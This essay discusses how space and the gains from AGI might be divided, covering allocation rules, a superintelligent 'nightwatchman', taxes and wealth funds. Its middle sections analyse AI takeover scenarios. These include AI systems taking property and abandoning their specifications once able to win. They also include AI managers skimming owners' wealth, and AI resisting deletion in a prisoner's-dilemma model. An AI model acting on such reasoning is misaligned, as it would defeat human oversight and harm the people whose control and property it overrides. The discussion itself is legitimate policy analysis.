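### Five ways to divide a thousand stars

In a hypothetical world, 100 people can reach 1,000 stars. Ten rich people each own 8% of the world's wealth, and the other ninety share the remaining 20% equally. One of the ten, Ada, owns the only probes.

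| Rule | Ada | Each of the other nine rich people | Each of the other ninety |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possession | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Shares by wealth | 80 | 80 | 2.2 |
| Equal shares, and half of the ninety sell theirs to the rich | 55 | 55 | 10, or 0 and the money |
| Equal shares that nobody can sell | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A tenth by wealth now, the rest equally later | 17 | 17 | 9.2 |

Goldstein and Salib defend first possession, also called "seizers keepers". They argue that when everyone owns a resource together, people overuse it and have too little reason to improve it. They also argue that when a resource has too many separate owners, any one of them can hold up a project by refusing to sell. They therefore prefer clear, individual property in medium-sized pieces, and think first possession is an acceptable way to create it.

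But first possession doesn't necessarily produce medium-sized pieces. In the example, Ada gets everything. The argument supports first possession only if many owners reach the resources at about the same time, or if a law limits how much each may take.

A first-come, first-served rule also encourages waste. If an asteroid worth $100 billion goes to whoever reaches it first, and ten companies have an equal chance, each can justify spending up to $10 billion on the race, so together they could spend as much as the asteroid is worth.

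Goldstein and Salib rely on trade to correct a bad initial division. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought doubt that trade could do this if both sides simply wanted as many resources as possible and didn't care when they got them, because neither would give up a galaxy for less than a galaxy. Goldstein and Salib answer that the two sides could still specialise. One civilisation might be better at designing engines and the other at turning matter into computers, so each could get more out of its galaxies by buying from the other. That is a good reason to expect trade, but this kind of trade makes both sides richer without making their shares much more equal.

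Resources in space could be divided in proportion to people's existing wealth or power. If the world's private wealth is $500 trillion, a division by wealth would give someone with $1 billion 200,000 stars in the Milky Way and 40,000 other galaxies. Someone with $1,000 would get a fifth of a star and a twenty-fifth of a galaxy. The rich and powerful might accept this rule because it would roughly preserve the share they already have.

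The result depends heavily on the date of the agreement, though. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped to write parts of *AI 2040*, gives the example of an American economy that grows 150% a year while China's grows 100%. If the two started equal and divided space by output on the first day, each would receive half. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times the size of China's, and the United States would get 90%. A country that expected to pull ahead would therefore want to wait, while its rival would want to sign immediately.

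A quick agreement also has dangers. *Carving up the future* gives the example of Spain and Portugal, which agreed to divide the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493. They had no proper maps, and Columbus insisted that he had reached Asia. The people already living in the Americas had no part in the negotiations. Governments that divided other galaxies this century would know even less about what they were giving away.

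Expecting bargaining power to decide people's share of the future could also make the AI race worse. The space supplement to *AI 2040* warns that people who expect this will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce its risks.

**Equal shares that people can sell.** In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, governments give claims to space to a wide range of people, who may trade them for property on Earth. The rich end up with much more of space than everyone else. A critic on the forum LessWrong compares this with Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy.

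Whether that would happen again depends on how badly people needed money. If the owners of all the world's physical capital, worth about $400 trillion, offered all of it for everyone else's claims, each person would get only about $50,000. A family in debt might accept, as many Russians sold their vouchers for whatever they could get during very high inflation. But in *AI 2040*, people receive large payments from the AI economy, so few would have to sell. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that there would be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell.

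People could still sell a galaxy too cheaply because they didn't know what it was worth. The supplement suggests making them wait before they can sell, although it calls this somewhat paternalistic. Waiting would give them time to learn the galaxy's value, but it wouldn't stop anyone who would rather have a beach house than a galaxy.

**Equal shares that people can't sell.** The LessWrong critic would ban all sales of these shares, loans secured on them, and thousand-year leases. The law already forbids people to sell their organs, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. The critic's main reason is that resources in space could extend people's lives as well as provide luxuries. A second mansion adds little to the first, but someone with a thousand galaxies might live a thousand times as long as someone with one.

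The objection about too many owners seems strongest here. Nobody could build a large project across ten people's stars if each had a veto. One solution is to give people a share of the output instead of a place. *Splitting the sun equally* suggests that each person could own one nine-billionth of the Sun's energy. That share is about a quarter of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, or roughly 2,000 times as much energy as humanity uses now. A company could run the collectors and pay everyone for their energy, much as companies pay shareholders today.

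A better objection in the same post is that such rules could do harm if they came too early. A company that collected 1% of the Sun's unused light would make whatever it sold extremely cheap and still leave plenty of light for everyone else. Equal shares would matter only once collectors were crowding each other out. A law could therefore let anyone collect sunlight free of charge up to some limit, perhaps 1% of the total, and charge for it after that.

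Resources in space could be released in stages. The *AI 2040* supplement considers handing out a tenth of the resources immediately, another tenth after 100 years, another after 1,000 years, and so on. The critic would first allocate everything within 1,000 light years, and leave each further shell of 1,000 light years to a later competition or public decision. The first region contains roughly ten million stars, about one in ten thousand of those in the Milky Way. Nearly everything would remain unallocated after the first round, and people could correct mistakes between rounds.

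Waiting would also forfeit few resources. As the universe expands, about one reachable galaxy in five billion moves out of reach each year. Ord counts 20 billion reachable galaxies, so about four would be lost each year, or about 400 over a century of discussion.

Later rounds would need a rule for people who multiplied to get a larger share. If one person in the example made 99 copies of herself before an equal division, she and her copies would receive half of the remaining stars. The critic suggests counting copies as one person. That works for exact copies, but it's much harder to decide how to count children designed by their parents to agree with them about everything.

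The winners of an early round could also use their gains to influence the next one, so an early tranche and each person's share of it should probably be small.

The epilogue also describes a plan to reserve 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. The critic doubts this would improve anyone's behaviour before AGI, because people who feared permanent inequality would try to get rich rather than be good. A prize this large would also attract people who were skilled at looking altruistic.

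All five rules assume that people will have something to divide, but a comment on *On owning galaxies* points out that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned.

### A guard on every probe

Every rule except first possession needs someone to stop people from taking stars that belong to others. Governments could do this together in the solar system, but elsewhere they would find out about a seizure too late to stop it. If someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not hear about it for millions of years, and they might then prefer to improve their own defences and leave the punishment to someone else.

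The *AI 2040* supplement briefly suggests putting a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every probe sent to another star, and Forethought develops the idea. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it for a state that protects people and property, enforces contracts and does nothing else. The proposal works as follows:

- The nightwatchman remains more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It watches industry and any new superintelligent AI so that nobody can build something able to defeat it.
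- It stops the colony from launching a probe unless the probe carries another nightwatchman. It also blocks launches that would seize other people's stars or break rules against wasteful racing.
- It enforces a short code that protects property and forbids anyone to destroy the universe or cause suffering on an enormous scale. In everything else, the colony governs itself.
- If two distant colonies make a contract, their nightwatchmen can check that each is keeping it.

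Without the last of these, trade between galaxies would require a great deal of trust. If a colony in Andromeda broke an agreement with a colony near Earth, the second colony would keep its side for 2.5 million years before it learned of the breach.

The code covers more than property because there are many places where something could go wrong. If each of 2 × 10^21 star systems had a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster, about two billion disasters would occur. If defence is easier than attack, most of these disasters might stay local. Even so, other colonies might be unable to stop a cruel colony from creating far more suffering than factory farming has.

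Vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that people with the most advanced technology possible could trigger it deliberately. The expected number of such disasters would stay below one only if each star system's chance of causing one were less than 5 in 10^22. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software could make a nightwatchman reliable enough.

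### The dangers of a permanent guard

A fault in the nightwatchman's design would be present in every colony, and no colony could resist it. Forethought suggests using several different designs, but this raises the chance that at least one is flawed. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using a single design means a 1% chance that the flaw affects every colony. Ten independent designs are very unlikely to fail together, but there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one is flawed. Ten designs would therefore be more dangerous than one if a flaw in any of them could let someone trigger vacuum decay.

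The code could also be wrong. If it were too broad or too hard to change, it could prevent moral progress for billions of years. If it were too narrow, people would find ways around it, and if it were too easy to change, someone might rewrite it for their own benefit. Forethought would let legitimate authorities send updates, perhaps after a universal vote, but does not settle who could vote. Updates would take millions of years to reach other galaxies, and the expansion of the universe would eventually stop them from arriving.

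Commenters on *AI 2040* disagree about how much the code should forbid. Some worry that people would tell their AI systems to keep whole colonies faithful to one religion or ideology forever. Others reply that tolerance has worked better than religious war, and that fixed beliefs would probably change over thousands of years. A rule against slavery and torture wouldn't settle this disagreement, and according to the supplement, defining even those two terms precisely might require superintelligent AI.

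A nightwatchman would also need extensive surveillance, perhaps of every large industrial site in every star system. A government could use the same technology to find dissidents. Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other. This would limit the surveillance, and a disaster like vacuum decay could no longer spread between galaxies, but nobody would be left to prevent extreme suffering.

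The guards would have to be ready before anyone launched the first probe that could start a race for other stars, because a guard sent later might never catch up with it. The agreement would therefore have to be made while everyone was still in the solar system. If one country had already taken 90% of the solar system by then, it could probably write the code alone. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes starting even earlier, with a superintelligent nightwatchman on Earth at the centre of a treaty between the United States and China.

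## Whether today's property claims would still hold

Most forecasts of who will be rich after AGI assume that a share bought today will still bring its owner an income once machines do all the work. For that to happen, four conditions have to hold:

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| People keep control of AI | AI systems take what they want |
| States enforce titles | Someone with more force ignores the share register |
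| Owners understand and direct their assets | Managers or machines run the assets for their own ends |
| Voters and rulers leave the claims alone | A government taxes them away or cancels them |

If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones above it held, the share would have a 66% chance of surviving. At 70% each, that chance would be 24%. Even then, the share could be a good investment if it would be worth a hundred times as much in the cases where it survived. Meeting one condition can also make another less likely, because a government strong enough to control superintelligent AI could also cancel anyone's shares.

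### Entries in a database

In *On owning galaxies*, Lermen argues that property rights are entries in government databases and last only while someone powerful enforces them. The Aztecs, for example, had a lot of gold but lost it because the Spanish had a stronger army. He expects superintelligent AI to be far stronger than any state. If such an AI had its own aims, it would have little reason to give the universe to people who might later replace it.

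Lermen thinks the claims would fail in milder cases too. A chief executive whose AI obeyed only him wouldn't resign just because the board had a legal right to remove him. Several AI systems might respect each other's property, since that takes fewer resources than war, without respecting people's property. And an AI that cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived, so investors' shares could become worthless even if everything went well.

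Scott Alexander replies in the comments that AI might preserve property simply by continuing to follow its existing rules. AI companies use a written specification to train their models to serve users well, obey national law and defer to some kind of board, the same instructions an employer would give a good remote worker. If superintelligent AI still followed them, the new economy could develop from the old one, and money could keep its value, partly because nobody would have time to replace the system.

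He also thinks a chief executive would struggle to change the rules secretly. The executive would need a loyal and extremely competent alignment team, months to retrain every important model, and no whistleblowers. His company would also have to be so far ahead that no other company or country could stop him. Another commenter answers that a whole company could turn its AI against the rest of the world without keeping any secrets from its own staff.

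Lermen's main reply is that companies wrote these specifications for chatbots, and a model that follows one when answering ordinary requests might stop following it once it could take over. He adds that under OpenAI's specification, models should not enforce the law, so they might not defend anyone's property. This second objection seems weaker, because an AI that never steals already protects property, and courts and police can enforce property rights on Earth, though Forethought doubts that they could do so between galaxies.

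In one ending of the "AI 2027" scenario, which Alexander helped to write, a small committee of officials and executives controls the AI. A reader expected this committee to displace shareholders, much as industrialists once displaced aristocrats. Alexander replied that a chief executive would need the support of the committee's other members to take control. Some of them might be large shareholders, and together they might choose to keep money. Shareholders would then still have little security, because their shares would survive only while a few powerful people found them useful.

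Owners could also lose their wealth legally. Lermen expects that a superintelligent AI could persuade people to sign everything away. Slower losses would be harder to notice. If an AI manager took 2% of a client's assets each year and invested them at the same return, it would hold more than half of the fortune after 35 years. The owner could hire another AI to check the manager, but would then depend on the second AI's loyalty.

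### The intelligence curse

States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI will remove this need, and with it the incentive for governments and companies to invest in ordinary people. They compare the result to oil-rich states that neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from oil instead of taxes on labour. They also expect social mobility to stop, because AI would do any work better than even exceptionally talented people could.

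*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without a coup or a rebellion. As AI systems did more of the work and made more of the decisions, the economy, culture and government would gradually stop responding to human interests. Taxes on AI profits might keep people from starving, but a state funded by those taxes would have little reason to let citizens influence it. Markets would increasingly serve whichever AI systems had the most to spend.

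Goldstein and Salib reply that people who receive transfers are still customers. If the state gave them half of all income, they would do much of the spending, and companies would compete to make what they wanted.

They also reject the comparison with oil states. That comparison draws on the work of the economist Hazem Beblawi, who was describing governments that live on income from abroad that only a few people are needed to collect. A government that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the AI's owners, who could refuse to pay or stop production. Norway's government has a large oil income and still answers to its voters.

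How much this helps depends on who owns the AI. The government needs millions of people if ownership is spread among them, but only five companies if those companies own all of it. If the government itself owns the only AGI, it is in much the same position as a Gulf monarchy with oil income. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, so it shows that a democracy can survive this kind of income, but not that one would develop under it.

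### Pensioners and voters

Rich countries pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the intelligence curse, in which governments look after only the people they need for production. But today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to receive them, and retired people have children who can strike or join the army, which is leverage that no one would have after full automation.

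Goldstein and Salib rely on votes instead. They use selectorate theory, which explains leaders' choices by how many supporters they need to stay in power. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend. A dictator who needs 1,000 generals and officials can give each of them $1 million. A president who needs 5 million voters could give each only $200, so she does better by building hospitals worth $500 to each of them. This works even if voters have no jobs, as long as the president needs their votes. If machines replaced the soldiers and police who might refuse to support a coup, a leader could find it easier to cancel an election.

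Goldstein and Salib point out that Karl Marx also expected falling wages and concentrated capital to cause a crisis, and that democracies responded with the welfare state. This precedent offers limited reassurance, because the workers who won those reforms could shut down factories by striking, and workers replaced by AI may lack that leverage.

### Being needed and being able to disrupt

People can lose their role in production and keep the power to disrupt it. A retired engineer adds nothing to a power station's output but might still know how to shut it down. Goldstein and Salib use a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the rich decide how much to share and the poor can revolt. These illustrative figures show what each side might agree to:

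| | Chance that a revolt succeeds | Output it destroys | Least the poor would accept | Most the rich would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary police | 5% | 20% | 4% of output | 24% of output |
| Robot police | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Robot police take away most of the poor's bargaining power, but growth could make up for it. If the economy had become a hundred times as large, 0.1% to 1.1% of output would equal 10% to 110% of everything produced today. (The table leaves out the danger to the rebels themselves, which would make them accept less.)

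The harder problem is getting the rich to keep their promise. If the risk of revolt is high this year and low next year, the poor expect the rich to stop paying next year, so they may revolt while they can. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, democracy solves this because the rich can't easily take the vote away. This suggests that people should secure their political rights while employers and armies still need human workers and soldiers.

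New technology could make revolt more or less likely. AI surveillance could detect every plot, while cheap and powerful weapons could make small groups more dangerous than ever. Drago and Laine worry that such threats would lead people to demand centralised control of AI. They therefore want to protect society from these threats without centralising control, spread AI widely and make institutions more democratic.

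### When democracy cancels the shares

Goldstein and Salib think that if one private company owned all AI labour, voters could easily expropriate it and share out the proceeds. They count this as a strength of democracy, but the company's shareholders would lose their entire stake. Democratic institutions might therefore survive the arrival of AGI by cancelling the claims that today's investors are counting on.

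Shareholders are most at risk when few people own shares. The richest tenth of American households hold 93% of public stocks, so if wages disappeared, most voters would gain from a very heavy tax on stocks. If most voters owned a substantial amount of stock, they would have a reason to protect it.

### Could property rights for AI systems keep the peace?

So far, people have been the only owners. In an earlier article, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people would be safer if AI systems could own property too. Under present law, an AI system belongs to a company, which may delete or reprogram it. An AI with different goals from its owner's therefore has reason to resist, and people have reason to strike first. The article models this as a prisoner's dilemma:

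| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and AI systems each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. A law against switching AI systems off might not help, because people would lose whatever the AI systems gained from it, so the AI systems would expect people to repeal it. Nobody could enforce a peace treaty either, since no court would remain after one side had destroyed the other.

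Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. In their model, each side gains 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. Owning property would also give AI systems something to lose, so fines could deter them from breaking the law.

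The model leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if the two sides are too impatient, no number of trades is enough. An endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth less than 5,000 today if each trade is discounted by more than 0.06% relative to the one before. At one trade a day, that is a discount of about 20% a year. An AI that expected people to have nothing useful to sell within a few years would discount future trade at least that steeply.

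Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if people have nothing to offer. They hope comparative advantage will keep human work useful, but this is less likely if AI systems are short of energy, which people also need, than if they are short of chips. The argument also fails if an AI is powerful enough to win a war while losing almost nothing.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in that conflict was becoming vastly more capable every year. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy or improve themselves, or full privacy rights. Those limits would work only if governments could still monitor and control AI.

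### Would AI systems come to own nearly everything?

AI systems might come to own most wealth without breaking any laws. If they started with 0.1% of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 40% a year while people's grew by 20%, they would own half of everything after about 45 years and 99% after about 75. People's own wealth would have grown more than 3,000-fold in the first 45 years, so they would not be poor. The greater danger is that people would have to rely on much richer and more capable AI owners to leave them alone.

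Guive Assadi argues in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that today's property claims would still hold. AI systems that relied on the property system would not rob or kill people, he says, because doing so would undermine a system that was extremely valuable to them. This incentive could get stronger as they got richer. AI systems that already owned 99% of everything would be worse off taking the rest if doing so reduced the value of all property by more than 1%.

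Lermen would answer that AI systems could rob people and still respect each other's property. Assadi suggests that they might fear being robbed next. A model that expected newer ones to surpass it would have good reason to defend a rule that protects owners who are no longer useful. This argument is fairly convincing if many AI systems compete, but much less so if one dominates or most are copies that trust each other.

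AI systems could also use votes to take people's property. If each had a vote, whoever could afford the most compute could create enough AI voters to win any election. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping AI systems' combined share of the vote, or excluding those that only carry out a particular person's wishes. AI systems could also have property rights without a vote, since American courts already enforce contracts for foreign companies, which can't vote.

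*Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post in favour of similar rights, admits that the idea seems risky and would probably be very unpopular. The rights would also be hard to reverse, because once AI systems owned most of the economy, trying to take back their property could start the conflict the rights were meant to prevent.

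## Ways to share the gains

A plan to share the gains from AI has to specify what the government taxes, what it gives people, and who controls the assets that produce the income. Almost any combination is possible. A tax on land, for example, could fund cash payments, free housing or shares in robot factories.

### Why a capital tax slows growth

In today's economy, a tax that reduces saving lowers output but doesn't permanently slow growth. If saving fell from 50% to 40% of output, with capital's exponent at one third, output would end up about 11% lower and then grow as fast as before.

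Under full automation, growth depends directly on saving, as the earlier formula g = sA − δ shows. If A is 0.7 and depreciation is 5%, an economy whose owners save half of their income grows 30% a year. Suppose the government taxes capital income at 20% and gives the revenue to people who spend it. The owners save half of the remaining 80%, so saving drops to 40% of output and growth to 23%. After 20 years, the economy is 63 times its original size, compared with 190 times without the tax.

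The recipients would still do very well, since a fifth of that output is more than 12 times everything the economy produced at the start. But at a tax rate of 10%, growth would be 26.5%, and after about 25 years the government would collect more each year than at 20%.

Growth slows in this example because the recipients spend money that the owners would have saved. Trammell and Patel add that the tax gives owners less reason to save. The government could avoid the first problem by handing out shares in firms that kept reinvesting half their profits. How much a tax slows growth therefore depends partly on what the government does with the money.

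### Alternatives to a capital tax

| Tax | Effect on saving | Can owners avoid it by moving machines abroad? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat consumption tax with equal payments | None | No | Wealth keeps concentrating |
| Progressive capital tax | Discourages it | Yes, without international agreement | Slower growth |
| Inheritance tax | Discourages it less | Partly | Governments collect it only once a generation |
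| Natural resource tax | Little or none | No | Raises at most about 5% of income |

A flat consumption tax doesn't penalise waiting to spend. Suppose it takes 20% of all spending and investments earn 30% a year. Someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods now or $104 worth next year, so waiting still brings 30% more. If the government instead took 20% of income from capital, they could buy $100 worth now or $124 worth next year, so waiting would bring only 24% more.

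However, the people who save most would pay very little. An owner who earned $500 million on a $1 billion fortune and spent $25 million would pay $5 million in tax, or 1% of that income. The fortune would still grow by 47.5% that year. Trammell and Patel accept that wealth would eventually become completely concentrated under this tax. The tax would satisfy someone who cared only about what people could buy, but not someone who worried about a few owners controlling the economy. Owners might also put off spending until a friendlier government cut the tax.

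Inheritance taxes do less to discourage saving because people generally care less about their heirs' spending than about their own. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and add to small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn.

At very high returns, though, an inheritance tax would come too rarely to offset widening wealth gaps, so governments would need to tax living owners too. In the earlier example, one saver saved 90% of their income and the other 60%. At a 5% return, the first would roughly double their wealth relative to the second over 50 years, and a 90% inheritance tax would more than reverse that. At a 50% return, the first saver's wealth would grow 235-fold relative to the second's, and the same tax would cut that ratio only by a factor of ten. Longer lives would make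 the problem worse because the tax would come even less often.

Taxes on land and minerals avoid most of these problems, because owners can't move the land or produce less of it. But if a field earns $1,000 a year in rent, nobody will want to own it once the yearly tax exceeds that. These taxes therefore can't raise more than natural resources' share of income, which is now about 5%. Assessors would also have to separate the value of the land from that of its buildings and irrigation.

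Five percent of world output could still be a lot of money. If the world produces $120 trillion a year, 5% comes to about $730 per person. If output rose a hundredfold, it would be $73,000. A resource tax might therefore be enough to keep everyone out of poverty, but it would leave owners of capital with most of the other 95%.

Trammell and Patel also suggest making the rich spend a minimum fraction of their wealth, as American foundations must. If the government confiscated whatever they failed to spend, the rule would amount to a 100% tax on saving above a certain level, so it would slow growth too.

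### Factories that leave within a year

Capital moves between countries mostly when owners build new machines abroad, not when they ship existing ones, and fast growth speeds this up. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but reinvests all profits in the other country. That country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years at a 5% return, or about seven months at a 100% return.

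If machines wear out or become obsolete quickly, a country has even less time to tax the ones it already has. Trammell and Patel cite a finding that graphics chips lose 30% of their value a year, so a country that stopped attracting new ones would soon have little left to tax.

Today many firms stay in high-tax countries because the skilled workers are there. Robot factories wouldn't need local workers, so their owners could build them in an empty desert, or perhaps eventually in international waters or space.

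Governments can pressure today's tax havens because the havens have small economies. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that didn't report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. A haven that attracted the world's robot factories might soon have a larger economy than the countries threatening it. Trammell and Patel hope AI could help governments detect cheating and make threats believable, but they call this hope tenuous.

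A consumption tax is harder to escape than a capital tax because owners pay it where they live, and people are less willing to move than to invest abroad. This advantage seems more important than the tax's effect on saving, at least until countries agree on a capital tax.

### Who controls the assets

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, set aside how governments raise the money and compare ways of distributing it. They assume AGI that can also do physical work. They argue that the main difference between the proposals is how much control people get over the capital that supports them. The table follows their order from least control to most, with basic services and grants of compute added:

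| Scheme | If the state stops paying | If the firm moves abroad | If recipients sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts continue while donors choose to give | Gifts can continue | Nothing to sell |
| Universal basic income | Income ends | The state may lose the tax that funds it | People can borrow against future payments unless the law forbids it |
| Universal basic services | Services end | The state may lose the tax that funds them | Little to sell |
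| Sovereign wealth fund | The fund keeps its shares, but people get nothing | Dividends continue | Only the state can sell |
| Universal basic capital | Dividends continue unless the state seizes the shares | Dividends continue | The seller loses the income and any votes |
| Capital with off switches | Owners can shut down their machines | The switch may still work | The buyer gets the machine and its switch |
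| Yearly grants of compute | Grants end | The state may have to rent elsewhere | People lose that year's use but get next year's grant |

**Philanthropy.** If almost everyone depended on gifts, a few owners could decide whether they ate, and generous people might change their minds after becoming that powerful. Trammell and Ho describe a world in which robot owners cooperate only with others who give, but know of nobody who proposes relying on this. Very rich owners could, however, give a lot while giving up little of their wealth. Bostrom (2025) calculates in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that one person with 1,000 galaxies could give everyone alive about ten solar systems by donating 0.1% of them.

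**Basic income and basic services.** Universal basic income pays everyone cash. Universal basic services would extend a Nordic welfare state to cover food and housing. Cash lets people choose what to buy, while free services protect them from rising prices. For example, if machines made most goods cheap but nursing still needed people, someone living on a fixed payment might be able to afford televisions but not much nursing care.

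Either scheme depends on the government continuing to tax the owners. Trammell and Ho point out that rich taxpayers already help to enforce taxes on one another, since their taxes fund the courts that punish tax evaders. This arrangement might continue without human workers, but it would fail if the richest owners agreed to stop paying at the same time.

A **sovereign wealth fund** is a state-owned investment fund. Alaska's pays residents a yearly dividend, while Norway's helps to pay for public services. If a company moves its factories abroad, the fund still owns its shares, so capital flight threatens the fund's income less than it threatens tax revenue.

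A public wealth fund's dividend is vulnerable to political decisions. Alaska's was $3,284 per person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in the US Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. A household that also had wages could cope with such swings, but one with no other income could not.

A national fund could invest everyone's money cheaply, including in private companies that small investors can't buy. Trammell and Patel note that even a state that owned all capital wouldn't have to plan the whole economy, because AI entrepreneurs could run competing companies for it. But whoever controlled that state would also control all the capital.

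Under **universal basic capital**, people would own the shares themselves, so a government that wanted to stop their income would have to seize their property rather than just cancel a payment. The main danger is that people would sell. If a $10,000 stake grew by 30% a year, it would be worth about $1.9 million after 20 years, and a family that had sold its stake and had no wages could never earn that back. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also stop people from selling shares in a failing company. An index fund that people couldn't withdraw from would reduce that problem.

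Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons not to just give people cash and let them buy shares. People used to wages might save too little, a government might be able to manage the assets more cheaply, and widespread ownership might protect everyone from a few powerful owners. The last reason seems strongest, because people who sell their shares bear the loss of income themselves, while everyone suffers if the buyers become powerful enough to control the government.

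**Off switches.** Each person would own particular machines and could quickly redirect, stop or even destroy them. This would restore some of the power that workers have when they strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a bad design would be extremely dangerous, but they use it to show how much control people could have.

A power station with 100,000 owners couldn't let any one of them turn it off. Bostrom suggests that several countries could hold keys to a data centre, which would run only while enough of them kept sending a signal. The power station's owners could use the same method, so that only a large group of them could stop it. They would still need to keep control of their keys, which might be difficult if robot police could seize them.

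**Grants of compute.** A government could give everyone computing time to use or rent out. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100 equivalents were working at the end of 2025, enough to give each person alive about 17 hours of one chip's time a year. If the stock doubled every ten months, each person's share would rise to about 1,100 hours a year after five years. Such a grant would be worth most when compute was scarce.

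Giving people chips would protect them only briefly if the government stopped paying them. A chip that lost 30% of its value each year would be worth about a sixth of its original price after five years. Owners would have to keep buying new ones, whereas a company can do this automatically for its shareholders.

### Agreements made before the gains arrive

A company may agree to share profits more readily while it doubts that they will ever exist. A windfall clause uses this uncertainty. Companies pledge in advance to give away part of any profits above an extremely high threshold, such as 1% of world output. (As an earlier section explained, a believable promise to share could also make companies less desperate to win the AI race.)

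Suppose a company pledges 20% of its profits above 1% of world output. If world output is $120 trillion, the threshold is $1.2 trillion. The company would owe nothing on a profit of $1 trillion, but on a profit of $3 trillion it would have to pay $360 billion, or about $44 for each person in the world.

Competition could therefore mean that no company owes anything under the clause. Ten companies that each earned 0.9% of world output would together earn 9% of it and owe nothing. A company could also reduce its reported profit by paying high prices to another company with the same owners. The greatest weakness is enforcement, since a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to refuse to pay. Handing over company stock in advance would be more reliable than this or other promises to share the gains.

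Bostrom proposes an open global investment model, in which one or more AGI companies sell shares to people and governments around the world, including in rival countries. Existing company law would protect the investors. The host country would regulate safety but promise not to nationalise the company, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreigners to sell. To make the promise more believable, the company could put data centres in several countries, and some of those countries could hold keys to shut down the data centres elsewhere.

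He compares this with an AGI project owned by the US government. Even if every American had an equal share, the other 95.8% of the world's population would have none, so the Gini coefficient of ownership would be about 0.96. He estimates that global stock ownership is slightly more equal, with a coefficient of perhaps 0.90–0.92.

That comparison makes the model look fairer than it is. An American with no savings would get an equal share of a national project but couldn't buy any shares in the open model. A poor person in Malawi would get nothing from either. Even someone who can pay $100 for stock has gained nothing yet, and profits later only if the company does better than the market expected.

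Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them. He also expects governments to tax some of the profits. But the protections that attract investors could make large-scale redistribution harder. He wants powerful people to own shares so that they will oppose confiscation, and they would probably oppose a steep capital tax for the same reason. So the model may be a poor way to support people who own nothing, even if it reassures rival countries.

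Anthropic's stock market listing moved the company closer to this model. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from selling shares to the public and to private investors. Google paid about $10 billion and Broadcom, another supplier, about $1 billion. Small savers could also buy shares, but would have little control over the company.

### Pledges, funds and laws in 2026

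On 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. At a $1 trillion valuation, those shares would be worth $50 billion, or about $6 per person worldwide. The board could add another 2% of shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a starting level, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). This somewhat resembles a windfall clause, except that the board can choose to add nothing.

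Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that Anthropic's planned fund may give money to charities or directly to "specific populations". Anthropic hadn't said who would choose the recipients. It planned to set the fund up as a limited liability company, which can pay individuals. Unlike a foundation, such a company doesn't have to distribute 5% of its assets each year, and it can disclose less about what it does. Anthropic says the fund and earlier pledges would together commit about 20% of its stock to the public good. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, separately committed $1 billion to grants.

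OpenAI has also proposed a national fund that would invest in AI-driven growth and pay the returns to citizens. Sam Altman suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to an American fund, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). President Trump called the general idea of making the public partners in AI companies "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The White House had released no details by July.

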